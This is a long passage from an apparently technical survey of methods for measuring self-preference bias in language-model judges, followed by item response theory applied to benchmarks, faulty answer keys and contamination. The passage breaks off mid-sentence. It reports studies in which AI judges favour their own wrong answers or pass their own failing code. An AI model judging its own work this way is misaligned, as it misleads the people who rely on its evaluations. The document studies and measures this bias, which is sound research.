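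Whether a judge appears to favour itself can depend on the standard used for comparison. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. The Llama judge gave Qwen 50.0%, so a panel contrast between the two would show Qwen favouring itself by 2.3 points. But the gold win rate was 54.5%, so by the DBG score, Qwen underrated its own answers by 2.2 points and the Llama judge underrated them by 4.5.

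The method assumes that the three gold judges' biases are small or cancel out. To check this, Chen, Wang and colleagues asked people to compare 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models. The larger model's win rate was 63% according to people and 66% according to the gold panel. Since people and the panel disagreed on 26 pairs, the standard error of this 3-point difference is about 5 points. The check could easily miss an error larger than many of the DBG scores, such as Qwen2.5-14B's score of 2.1. Estimating the gold panel's error to within 2 points would take about 2,500 human comparisons.

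Percentage points also make judges hard to compare. Qwen2.5-32B gave itself a win rate of 62.8% against a gold rate of 60.2%, for a DBG score of 2.6. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on the same base, gave itself 93.0% against 92.4%, for a score of 0.6. QwQ's answers won so often that favouritism had little room to raise the rate. In logits, the two gaps are much closer, at 0.11 and 0.09.

A more serious weakness is that the DBG score can confuse poor judging with favouritism. It has no equivalent of β, so using it assumes that every judge responds to quality as strongly as the gold panel does. A judge that chooses at random shows no favouritism, but it gives its own answers a win rate of 50%. Its DBG score is therefore 42 points if the gold panel gives those answers a win rate of 8%, and −42 if the panel gives them 92%.

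This probably explains the largest score in the study, 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model whose answers were compared with those of Llama-3.1-70B. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models have less self-preference, but their data fit at least as well with larger models being better at telling good answers from bad ones.

### Tasks with an answer key

An answer key avoids the question of who judges the gold judges. Chen, Wei and colleagues had 11 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics (MATH500), factual questions (MMLU) and programming (MBPP+). They looked at questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct and calculated two rates:

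justified share = own correct answers chosen / all own answers chosen

harmful rate = own wrong answers chosen / all questions where only the other model was right

They call the two behaviours "legitimate" and "harmful" self-preference. Models that solved problems better were generally better judges, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tasks. They also chose their own answers more often, and those choices were usually correct. On MATH500, 96.6% of the choices that Qwen2.5-72B made in its own favour were correct. But its rate of harmful self-preference was 86%, meaning that it chose its own answer in 86% of the cases where that answer was wrong and the other was right.

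Both figures can be true because Qwen's answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose that Qwen is right in 96 of 100 such comparisons, and that it chooses its own answer in all 96 and in 86% of the four where it is wrong. Its justified share is then 96 / (96 + 3.4), or about 97%. A judge that always chose its own answer, without reading either, would score 96%. The justified share therefore mainly reflects the model's mathematical ability and is a poor measure of its fairness.

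Quality can't explain the preference for wrong answers that the harmful rate measures, but a judge can prefer a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it. Whatever led Qwen to answer these questions wrongly may also mislead it when it judges them. Strong models also fail mainly on hard questions, which are hard to judge too. This could explain why Chen, Wei and colleagues found higher harmful rates among stronger models.

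### Would the judge choose another model's wrong answer?

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), adds the missing comparison using a method it calls the evaluator quality baseline.

1. Find a question where the judge's own answer is worse than a competitor's, according to an answer key or gold verdict.
2. Record the probability that the judge chooses its own answer over the competitor's, averaged over both orders.
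3. Find another model whose answer to the same question is also worse than the competitor's.
4. Put that answer in place of the judge's own and record the probability again.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the differences over all such questions.

In DIF terms, the method matches answers on quality by comparing wrong answers only with other wrong answers, then checks whether the author affects how often the judge chooses an answer. A judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones will choose both wrong answers about equally often, so the difference between the two rates will be near zero.

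The study applied this to 37,448 comparisons from earlier experiments, including those of both Chen teams. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge and task | Chooses its own worse answer | Chooses another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
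| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had a DBG score of 41.7, was choosing at random. GPT-4 chose its own worse summaries less often than it chose other models'. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong maths answers by 20 points. Its raw rate of 54.1% is well below the 86% in the original study, probably in part because the new study averages probabilities, while the original counted verdicts.

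According to the paper, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference overall exceeds the baseline, so 89.6% disappears. The average reduction was 99% on MATH500, 89% on programming, 83% on translation, 79% on general instructions and 68% on truthfulness. The abstract of the ICML version reports that 51% of the examples from earlier work still show statistically significant self-preference. A plain-language summary on the conference site instead applies the 89.6% to the number of reported instances, which is inconsistent with the 51%. On MMLU, for example, seven of the 11 judges kept a significant preference for themselves. The most consistent reading is that about nine tenths of the measured amount disappears, while about half of the cases keep some self-preference.

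The nine-tenths reduction is not the share of self-preference that was spurious, because most of it comes from removing a component that never measured favouritism. Even a judge that flips a coin starts with a raw rate of 50%. Averaging across judges also cancels negative differences against positive ones, so MATH500 can show a 99% reduction even though Qwen2.5-72B favours itself by 20 points.

The matching is also fairly coarse. Two answers can both be wrong while one is far more convincing, and a strong model's mistakes are probably more convincing than a weak model's. This would exaggerate self-preference in strong judges. In a check on the three tasks with answer keys, the study kept only the two substitute models closest to each judge in accuracy. The average difference fell from 12.8 points to 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B and from 11.6 to 3.9 for Qwen2.5-32B. The smaller figures are less precise,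 with standard errors of about 4 points, but they suggest that part of the remaining self-preference was a difference in quality.

Another check kept only substitutes that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge, so the judge's belief in that answer can't explain a preference for its own version. The differences were 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, so these judges seem to respond to something in their own solutions besides the final answer. Most of the smaller judges showed no such preference.

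Having judges reason step by step before giving a verdict is a popular remedy for favouritism, and Chen, Wei and colleagues found that harmful rates fell when judges did so. The benefit was inconsistent when measured against the baseline of other models' wrong answers. With reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B's self-preference on MMLU fell from 23.3 points to 9.7, but Qwen2.5-7B's on MATH500 rose from 9.4 to 18.9. Reasoning may often make a judge more accurate without making it fairer to other models.

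For open-ended tasks such as translation, the study has no answer key, so it takes its labels from the same three models as the DBG score. Errors in these labels distort the result less than they would in a simple subtraction, because they affect both the judge's own answers and the substitutes. But the errors cancel only if those three models treat the judge's answers and the substitutes equally.

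### Pairs that other models certify as equal

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compare answers of equal quality instead of wrong ones, because a fair judge has no reason to prefer its own answer over an equally good one. Their method is meant to work without human labels, and they put the cost of scoring at $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human scoring.

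Twenty models answered 100 everyday prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 10 on five criteria, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones by other models, in both orders. The self-preference score is

rate of choosing its own answer in both orders − baseline rate

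For the baseline, the judge compares equally good answers from two other models, one of which the analyst has designated as the target, and the analyst records how often the judge chooses the target's answer in both orders. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, 0.307, because it chose its own answers 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, because it chose its own answers 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%.

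Yang and colleagues also tested whether each model could pick the better answer when the scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Thirteen of the 20 did so at least 80% of the time. Of these, six clearly favoured their own answers, four clearly marked them down, and three were close to neutral. This test guards against the coin-flipping problem that affects the DBG score. The results by task type are less reliable, because two tables in the paper list different text generation scores for the thinking version of Qwen3-235B, 0.86 in one and 0.336 in the other.

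The baseline can't remove a judge's general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues expect it to. The method uses every pair of other models' answers and treats each answer in turn as the target. A judge that consistently prefers the longer answer therefore chooses the target in one case and rejects it in the other. As a result, the baseline is always half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever its preferences. It does usefully correct for judges whose choice changes with the order of the answers, but a judge that prefers long answers from any model and writes long answers itself will still get a positive score.

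### Who certifies that two answers are equal?

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the answers, so the method relies on two models instead of human labels. The two often disagree about the same answer: their scores differed by 0.54 points on average, and fewer than half were within 0.25 points of each other. If their errors are independent, the measured gap between two answers has a random error of roughly half a point, twice the largest difference that the method treats as equal. A strong model's answers will therefore tend to be somewhat better than the answers they are matched with, and its self-preference will look too high, as it does in a regression with a noisy reference.

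Favouritism in the certifiers is harder to deal with. Suppose they overrate one author by half a point. Its answers are then matched with answers that are really half a point better, so even if it judges fairly, it will tend to choose the other answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may underrate its own answers, or GPT-5 and Gemini may overrate them and Claude may be correcting for this. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. A judge that overrates its own answers as much as the certifiers do would also look neutral.

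Yang and colleagues kept the certifiers' own answers out of the comparison to avoid family bias. But two of the 20 models were Gemma models, which Google makes, as it does Gemini. The DBG study has the same overlap. If Gemini favours other Google models, Gemma's certified scores are too high, and its true self-preference is higher than the 0.15 and 0.18 that Yang and colleagues found.

Yang and colleagues used people to validate the method. Three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, concentrating on close cases, and agreed with the certifiers on 79.8% of pairs, a respectable rate for difficult comparisons. However, the overall rate doesn't show the direction of the disagreements, so the certifiers could still consistently overrate one author and underrate another. A more useful check would compare human and certifier scores separately for each author. Yang and colleagues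 acknowledge that their results depend on the benchmark judges and that they have not separated self-preference from family preference.

### Ranking the methods by outside information

The table runs from the method that needs the most outside information to the one that needs the least.

| Method | Outside information | What the analyst has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on human scores | Several human ratings of every answer | The raters are fair to all authors, and random error in their ratings is small or corrected |
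| Evaluator quality baseline | An answer key, and other models' wrong answers | The wrong answers are equally convincing |
| Harmful rate | An answer key | A fair judge would recognise its own wrong answers |
| DBG score | Verdicts from three trusted models | The models' biases cancel out, and the judge discriminates as well as they do |
| Equal-quality pairs | Scores from two trusted models | The models are fair to all authors, and their errors are small |
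| Panel contrasts | None | The other judges are fair on average |

The methods are not listed in order of reliability. An answer key costs much less than thousands of human ratings and contains fewer errors, so the evaluator quality baseline is probably the best choice where a key exists. It can't measure favouritism on essays or advice, where keys don't exist and judges may respond more to style. There, human scores are the only anchor in the table that doesn't depend on other language models, but each answer needs enough raters to keep the error in its score small.

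A method's place in the table can also change with the data. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced their annotators with models, their regression needed no more outside information than equal-quality pairs do. It still had an advantage over the DBG score because it estimates each judge's discrimination instead of assuming it. An analyst who can afford only a few hundred human ratings could use them to estimate how much the trusted models overrate each author, then subtract that error from the measurements that rely on those models.

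## When a judge's extra support for an author is not bias

Suppose a judge regularly scores one author higher than the other judges do. This would count as favouritism in a panel contrast, but perhaps the judge prefers short answers and this author gains most because it writes the most of them. The judge would then give the same credit to a short answer by anyone else. A doctor looking something up between patients might share that preference, though a student might want a full explanation.

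Extra support of this kind has at least three possible explanations.

| Explanation | What raises the grade | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Source favouritism | The judge's belief about who wrote the answer | Hiding or changing the author's identity |
| Familiarity | Wording that the judge finds easy to predict | Judges unrelated to the author, or reworded answers |
| A different standard | A merit that this judge weighs more than others do, and that this author's answers have more of | Deciding how much the merit should count |

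Source favouritism and familiarity both give an author credit that its answers haven't earned. A different standard may or may not do so.

### A trait that the model leaves out

*DIF* analysis usually matches answers on a single trait, θ. *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* (2025) adds a second one, η (eta), which it calls a nuisance trait. DIF appears when the response depends on η and the two groups have different distributions of η. For the judge that values brevity, the model could be

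logit P(pass) = θ − α + λη

Here θ is the answer's quality apart from its length, α is the judge's severity, η is 1 for a brief answer and 0 for a long one, and λ is the weight the judge gives to brevity. The formula has no term for the author. If λ is 1 and θ equals α, the judge passes 73% of brief answers and 50% of long ones, whoever wrote them.

Now suppose that 80% of one author's answers are brief, compared with 30% of everyone else's. The judge will pass 68% of that author's answers and 57% of the others. An analyst who matches the answers on θ alone will find a gap of 11 percentage points and report DIF. Wallin and Huang give the general formula:

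P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = ∫ P(Y = 1 | t) f(t | S = s, G = g) dt

S is the matching score, and t stands for all the traits that affect the grade. The judge applies the same rule, P(Y = 1 | t), to every author. The gap comes from f, because answers with the same matching score can still differ in brevity.

Matching on brevity as well would remove the gap, which would show that the gap came from brevity. Whether it was bias depends on w, the weight of brevity in the intended standard. The author's answers are brief 50 percentage points more often than the others, so the judge's unearned credit averages (λ − w) × 0.5 logits. The table also shows the result for judges that ignore brevity.

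| Intended weight of brevity (w) | Bias towards the brief author, judge that values brevity | Bias towards the brief author, judges that ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.50 |

The grades are the same in all three rows. If the standard gives brevity its full weight, the judge that differs from the others is the only fair one on the panel.

### Exam questions on planned sub-topics

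Exam designers face the same question when a flagged item tests something that belongs in the exam. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, studied 42,180 English and mathematics questions from American state tests for grades 3 to 11. They trained a language model to predict each question's DIF from its text, then used a method called SHAP to divide each prediction into contributions from individual words. They did this for eight pairs of groups, such as girls and boys, or English learners and other students.

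Many of the influential words related to ordinary school skills. Among students with equal overall scores, "summarize", "narrator" and "inference" were associated with questions that favoured girls, and "rounded", "growth" and "nearest" with questions that favoured boys. "Multiplication" and "equation" were associated with questions that favoured Black students over White students. Maeda and Lu concluded that most of these words probably reflected minor sub-topics in the test's blueprint, the plan for what it should cover. Removing such questions would make the test worse at measuring what its designers intended.

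They also suggest why a test might flag only the writing questions. Suppose that, relative to boys, girls do 0.6 logits better on writing than on the rest of the test, and writing makes up a fifth of the questions. If matching on the whole test sets the average DIF to zero, the writing questions will favour girls by 0.48 logits and the others will favour boys by 0.12. Only the writing questions exceed the 0.43 logits needed for class B. Likewise, if one judge in a panel of five rewards brevity, a DIF test may flag that judge alone, even though the disagreement is as much about the four judges that ignore brevity as about the one that rewards it.

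No test blueprint requires the names "John", "Karen" and "Aaron", yet they were associated with questions that favoured White students. The word lists are only suggestive, though. The model explained 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys, but just 4% between Native American and White students, where the data were sparse. The associations are also only correlations, so deleting "read the following story" from a question might not change its DIF if one group is simply better at reading stories.

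### Do judges have different standards?

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. When two judges chose different overall winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, excluding two judges with severe position bias. For one pair of answers about why a second batch of pancakes browns faster, 18 of the 21 judges found the shorter answer more concise, and all 21 found the longer one deeper. Judges can agree on which answer is more concise and which is deeper, and still disagree about which is better.

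Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each judge gave each attribute. The weights were very stable within a judge, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99, but their average correlation between judges was only 0.61, so judges do seem to have different priorities. But different priorities can't explain every disagreement, because when judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time.

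An analyst could check for favouritism by estimating a judge's weights from answers by unrelated authors, then using them to predict its verdicts on the author in question. The weights would not explain any support beyond that prediction. The attribute comparisons should come from other judges, since a judge that favours an author may also overrate the clarity of that author's answers. Using other judges' comparisons seems feasible, because a shared set predicted each judge's verdicts about as well as the judge's own comparisons did.

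The check still can't determine how much brevity should count. Longer answers tended to win in one reference dataset, Nectar, but lose in another, PPE Best-of-K. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three judges favoured longer responses but a fourth, Skywork, did not. It advises users to decide which biases are acceptable for their purpose.

A scoring rubric may also leave open which answer should win. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave judges exact scores on several criteria but no rule for trading one criterion against another. Six open-weight judges picked winners that the rubric did not support in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. If a rubric asks for accuracy and concision without ranking them, there may be no correct verdict for the judge that favors brevity to depart from.

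Programming tests leave much less room for different standards. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 judges whether programs would pass particular tests, then compared the verdicts with the actual results. Eight judges were significantly more likely to pass failing code if they had written it than if an unrelated model had. For GPT-5, the ratio was 20 to 1.

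A preference for brevity cannot justify passing code that fails. But GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so its ratio probably compares its errors on its own code with a very low error rate on other models' code. Its own mistakes may also be harder for it to spot, and a judge that misread a task when writing the program may misread it again when grading. The result rules out a legitimate difference in standards, but it doesn't show that authorship itself influenced the judge's verdicts.

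### Text that the judge finds predictable

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. *Who Judges Matters*, the study of four model families grading one another, used these probabilities to measure familiarity. For each answer, the researchers averaged the logarithms of the probabilities that the judge gave to the actual tokens. The average was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for other answers, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%.

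The researchers then added this measure to a regression that already controlled for estimated quality, style and length. The same-family coefficient fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 logits. As an odds ratio, the judge's preference for its own family fell from 1.35 to 1.12. The drop in logits roughly equals the effect of likelihood (0.144 logits per standard deviation) multiplied by the extra likelihood of same-family answers (about 1.3 standard deviations).

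Awuni and colleagues reject, with good reason, the conclusion that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Shared training could make a family's answers predictable to its judge and also give both the same standards. If a company trains its models both to write briefly and to reward brevity, likelihood will account for some of the effect of brevity. Predictable text may also be clearer, in which case part of the drop in family preference reflects quality that the judge should reward.

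Adding predictability to a logistic model can also change the family coefficient for purely mathematical reasons, even when predictability explains none of the difference between the groups. Suppose a judge favours its family by 1 logit, and predictability raises or lowers the logit by 2, equally often for both groups of authors. With pass rates around 50%, the family coefficient is 1 if the model includes predictability and about 0.43 if it doesn't. This matters little here, because a predictability effect of 0.144 logits per standard deviation would change the family coefficient by less than 1%.

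Other errors could make 61% too low. The researchers measured likelihood over only the first 400 characters of each answer, so some familiarity may remain in the 0.116. That remainder could also include differences in standards, so it is not a measure of source favouritism. Wallin and Huang give a similar warning about response times in exams. A fast response can mean fluency, guessing or boredom, and the drop in DIF after adjusting for speed is not the amount of DIF that speed explains.

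The controls for length don't rule out the brevity explanation. Before the researchers added likelihood, the coefficient stayed between 0.27 and 0.30 as they added controls for quality, style, length and other features. But their model used one length coefficient for all judges, so it could adjust only for a length preference that the judges share. Testing the brevity explanation would require a separate length coefficient for each judge.

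### Grades that follow a label

In Chae and colleagues' story-selection experiment, ten models chose from the same list. Under blind grading, average self-preference nearly vanished when the researchers excluded the two least discriminating judges. The selections were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made them 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

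This result seems to be weaker evidence against familiarity than Chae and colleagues suggest. They argue that a judge should find its own pattern of choices familiar, but the sentences were the same for everyone, so no model's wording was easier to predict. Familiar wording could still cause self-preference in ordinary text, and so could a judge's ability to recognise its own style. The result counts somewhat against the different-standard explanation, at least for this task, because a model that chose constraints by its own standard should also have scored them highly.

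In a second experiment, the researchers told the judges who had made each selection, but what they said was true only half the time. They formed 40 pairs for each judge. Each pair contained one selection by the judge and one by another model, and the judge had given the two nearly equal blind scores. The researchers described each selection as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", without naming any model.

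Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with labeling it as another model's. The actual author changed the score by only 0.02 points, as expected, because the researchers had matched the pairs on the judge's own scores. Compared with blind grading, six of the ten judges raised scores under the "self" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, raised them by 0.30 points and lowered them by 0.34. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro clearly raised "self" scores but did not lower "other" scores, while GPT-5.5 did the reverse. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels.

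On ten-point scales, labelling a research proposal as the judge's own work (the "self" label) raised its overall score by 0.20 and its novelty score by 0.24 but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. Judges therefore favour work overall when told that they wrote it.

It is less clear how much this matters when nobody tells the judge. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, self-preference was slightly weaker with names than without them. A judge may connect a product name with itself less readily than the words "your own". Still, most of the preference in that study must have come from something in the answers.

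Length alone doesn't explain judges' self-preference. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, but judges showed less self-preference on answers that were longer than usual for their author. In the simulated consultations, judges showed more self-preference on such answers.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Awuni and colleagues propose varying predictability while holding quality fixed. Separating all three explanations would also require varying the label and brevity, the merit that the judge may value in this case.

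1. Collect answers from several authors and have human editors write a brief and a full version of each, with the same essential facts.
2. Reword each version in two ways that human raters consider equally good but that differ in how predictable they are to the judge.
3. Label each copy at random as the judge's own work or another model's, and keep some copies unlabelled.
4. Have the judge score every copy separately, and estimate the effects of the label, predictability, brevity and the original author.

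| Explanation | Effect of changing the label | Effect of changing predictability | Effect of changing length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source favouritism | Yes | None, unless the judge uses it to guess the author | None |
| Familiarity | None | Yes | None |
| A different standard | None | None | Yes |

More than one effect may appear, and the size of each would show how much it contributes. The unlabelled copies would help with the exception in the table, because if the judge uses predictable wording to guess that it wrote an answer, predictability should matter more when there is no label. Using two judges would also guard against mistakes by the human raters. If one wording is more predictable to judge A and the other to judge B, any difference in quality that both judges value equally will cancel when the analyst compares the two judges.

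The experiment would need about 3,700 independent pass/fail grades per judge to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.183 logits, the size of the drop in *Who Judges Matters*, at the 5% level. With two lengths, two wordings and two labels, each answer would have eight versions, so the experiment would need roughly 470 answers, plus the unlabelled copies. Comparing versions of the same answer directly would probably reduce the number needed.

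An effect of length would count as bias only if it departed from a stated standard. The researchers should therefore repeat the test with instructions on how much brevity is worth. A judge that still rewards short answers after being told to ignore length fails to apply the standard. This could well happen, since in the experiment by Pan and colleagues, all 577 choices that stayed the same when the answers swapped places followed a majority rule that the instructions had explicitly banned.

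## Item response theory on language model benchmarks and its limits

In most applications of item response theory to language models, the models are the test-takers, the questions of a benchmark are the items, and an answer key, rather than a judge, usually determines which responses are correct. θ is a model's ability and b is a question's difficulty. Some of these datasets cover thousands of models, so the theory's assumptions can be tested better on them than on any panel of judges. Researchers have also searched these datasets for DIF, looking for it in questions instead of judges.

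### Building scales

An average score counts every question equally, so 70% on an easy test means less than 70% on a hard one. Item response theory (IRT) puts models and questions on one scale, which lets researchers compare models that answered different questions. In 2016, John Lalor, Hao Wu and Hong Yu built one of the first such scales for language systems, using answers from people. In *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019), they compared question parameters estimated from people with those estimated from "artificial crowds" of neural networks. Most later work on benchmarks uses only models as test-takers.

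### Shorter and adaptive tests

A question says little about a model that is almost certain to pass it or almost certain to fail it. Under the two-parameter model, the information that a question gives about a model of ability θ is

I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

Suppose a model has ability 2 and every question has a discrimination of 1. A question of difficulty 2 gives 0.25 units of information, but a question of difficulty −1, which the model passes 95% of the time, gives only 0.045. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so 100 of the harder questions reduce it to 0.20. Reaching the same standard error with the easier questions would take about 550 of them.

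Many questions in large benchmarks add little information about a model's ability. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) used IRT to replace full benchmarks with small, well-chosen samples. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) found high correlations within and between benchmarks and concluded that many questions are redundant. Adaptive testing goes further by choosing questions for each model. After each response, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and selects the question that is most informative at that estimate. *Fluid Benchmarking* (2025) applied this procedure to language models, including models still in pretraining.

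*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) evaluates fixed and adaptive short tests on models that weren't used to choose the questions. The data covered 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. In each of 20 random splits, the researchers estimated the question parameters from three quarters of the models and used the short tests to predict the full scores of the rest. The accompanying post reports that 1% to 3% of the questions were enough to predict a model's performance.

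IRT can also separate models that have nearly the same benchmark score. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on a set of red-teaming prompts, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. These differences call for some caution, because a model's exact place near the top depends on a handful of failures. If the discrimination is 1, for example, a model of ability 6 passes a question of difficulty 1 more than 99% of the time.

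### PSN-IRT: 12 models and 41,871 questions

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, used IRT to assess the benchmarks themselves. Their method, PSN-IRT, has two neural networks. One learns an ability for each model, and the other learns four parameters for each question. A formula then combines them into a probability of success:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

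Here c is the chance that a very weak model succeeds, for instance by guessing, and d is the chance that a very strong model does. The value of d is near 1 for a clear question and lower for one that is ambiguous or has a wrong answer key.

The data came from 11 benchmarks and 12 models. Eight of the models, including DeepSeek-V3, were strong at the time, and four were much weaker. PSN-IRT correctly predicted 80% of held-out responses, compared with 72% for the best conventional way of fitting the same formula. Few questions had a difficulty above 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0. A model of ability 3 would pass a question of difficulty 1 about 88% of the time, assuming a discrimination of 1 and no guessing, so even the hardest questions posed little challenge to the best models. Some questions had unusually high values of c, which may mean that they were in the models'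 training data. Low values of d were common in two science benchmarks, TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond.

Zhou and colleagues then selected the 1,000 most informative questions and compared the resulting ranking with human preferences from two public leaderboards. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Among the strong models, τ was 0.90 for the selected questions and 0.24 for all 41,871.

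That is a large improvement, but the reported values are consistent with a comparison of only seven models, or 21 pairs, in which the short test ordered 20 pairs correctly and the full set 13. The question parameters also seem to come from the same models' responses, so the gain might be smaller for new models.

Choosing questions by discrimination alone worked badly. Every strong model passed the 1,000 most discriminating questions, so those questions separated strong models from weak ones but gave all the strong models the same score. High discrimination helps only if the question's difficulty is close to the abilities of the models being compared. Similarly, a judge may be best at telling terrible answers from acceptable ones, but that skill doesn't help when all the answers are good.

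### Finding faulty questions

When a question's answer key is wrong, strong models often "fail" the question while weaker ones "pass" it. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common assumption that a model's average score captures its ability. They prove that, given local independence, the Rasch model follows from this assumption, and success on any question should then correlate positively with success on the others. Human reviewers check the questions that break this rule. Across nine benchmarks, they confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions.

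A few bad questions can greatly change how models rank when their scores are close. Truong and colleagues cite a revision of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 5% of which were invalid. DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top after the revision.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) use the four-parameter formula to look for wrong keys. They fit each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. When d is 0, the curve can only fall as ability rises. If that version fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the key, and the key is probably wrong. In a test with 114 models and seven benchmarks, GPT-5.4 combined the verdicts of several strong models and judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong keys. This figure therefore partly measures agreement among AI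 systems.

Four of the seven benchmarks test judges and reward models, which score answers during training. When a benchmark label is wrong, a judge that gives the correct answer loses points, so these errors also affect anyone who uses the benchmarks' labels as gold labels. The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 matched 78% of the suspected wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suspect that it either saw the benchmark data in training or overfit the benchmarks.

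### Questions that favour a model family

DIF affects some groups more than others, whereas a faulty question misleads everyone. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for questions that are easier for some model families than for others of equal ability. They compared Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi models on five benchmarks, using response data for 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark. They used one set of models to choose the questions and ranked a separate set.

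1. Divide the people and organisations that uploaded the models into two halves.
2. In one half, estimate how much easier or harder each question is for each family, after adjusting for several dimensions of ability.
3. Within each topic and level of difficulty, keep the half of the questions that differ least between the most and least favoured families.
4. Rank the models in the other half on these questions, then swap the halves and repeat.
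5. Do the same with 1,000 random selections that have the same length and mix of questions.

The random selections are needed because any shorter test will reverse some close results by chance. The table covers pairs of models from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point of each other.

| Benchmark | Close pairs | Reversed with low-DIF questions | Reversed with random questions (median) |
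|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, the original order of a close pair predicted the new order barely better than chance. The overall rankings hardly changed, though. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all cross-family pairs switched places, and the old and new rankings had Kendall correlations of 0.90 to 0.95. WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, showed no extra reversals.

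Family DIF doesn't explain all the extra reversals on the other four benchmarks. Close pairs from the same family also switched places about 10 percentage points more often with low-DIF questions than with random ones, so the low-DIF questions must differ from the rest in other ways too. The excess was 6.7 to 18.0 points larger for cross-family pairs. The total excess also depends on the adjustment for ability. A different fitting method reduced it from 17–29 points to 7.5–23 points across the four benchmarks.

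No family gained or lost consistently across the benchmarks. The DIF was fairly stable, since questions that strongly separated the families in one half of the data tended to do so in the other. But two AI annotators who compared 250 of these questions with 250 matched ones found no type of content that explained the DIF.

A question's DIF may come from a skill that belongs in the benchmark, so removing the flagged questions would not necessarily make a better test, and Zheng and Yang don't recommend it. Their result means that a lead of less than one point often depends on which questions are included, even in a benchmark with thousands of them.

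### Contamination as DIF

Contamination occurs when a model is trained on test questions. It fits the definition of DIF, because a model that has memorized a question is more likely to answer it correctly than an equally able model that was never trained on it. Sorting models into these two groups is difficult because developers rarely disclose which questions were in the training data.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, first tried comparing models released before a benchmark with models released after it. In the PSN-IRT data, nine of the 11 benchmarks had no earlier models. In a larger set of 69 models, the earlier ones were few and weak. The estimated effect on GSM8K was +1.72 logits when every question counted equally and −0.78 when precise estimates counted more. Because its sign depends on the weighting,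 this estimate is not usable as a measure of contamination.

They then compared each model with itself, using original questions and paraphrases that require the same skill. The contamination measure is

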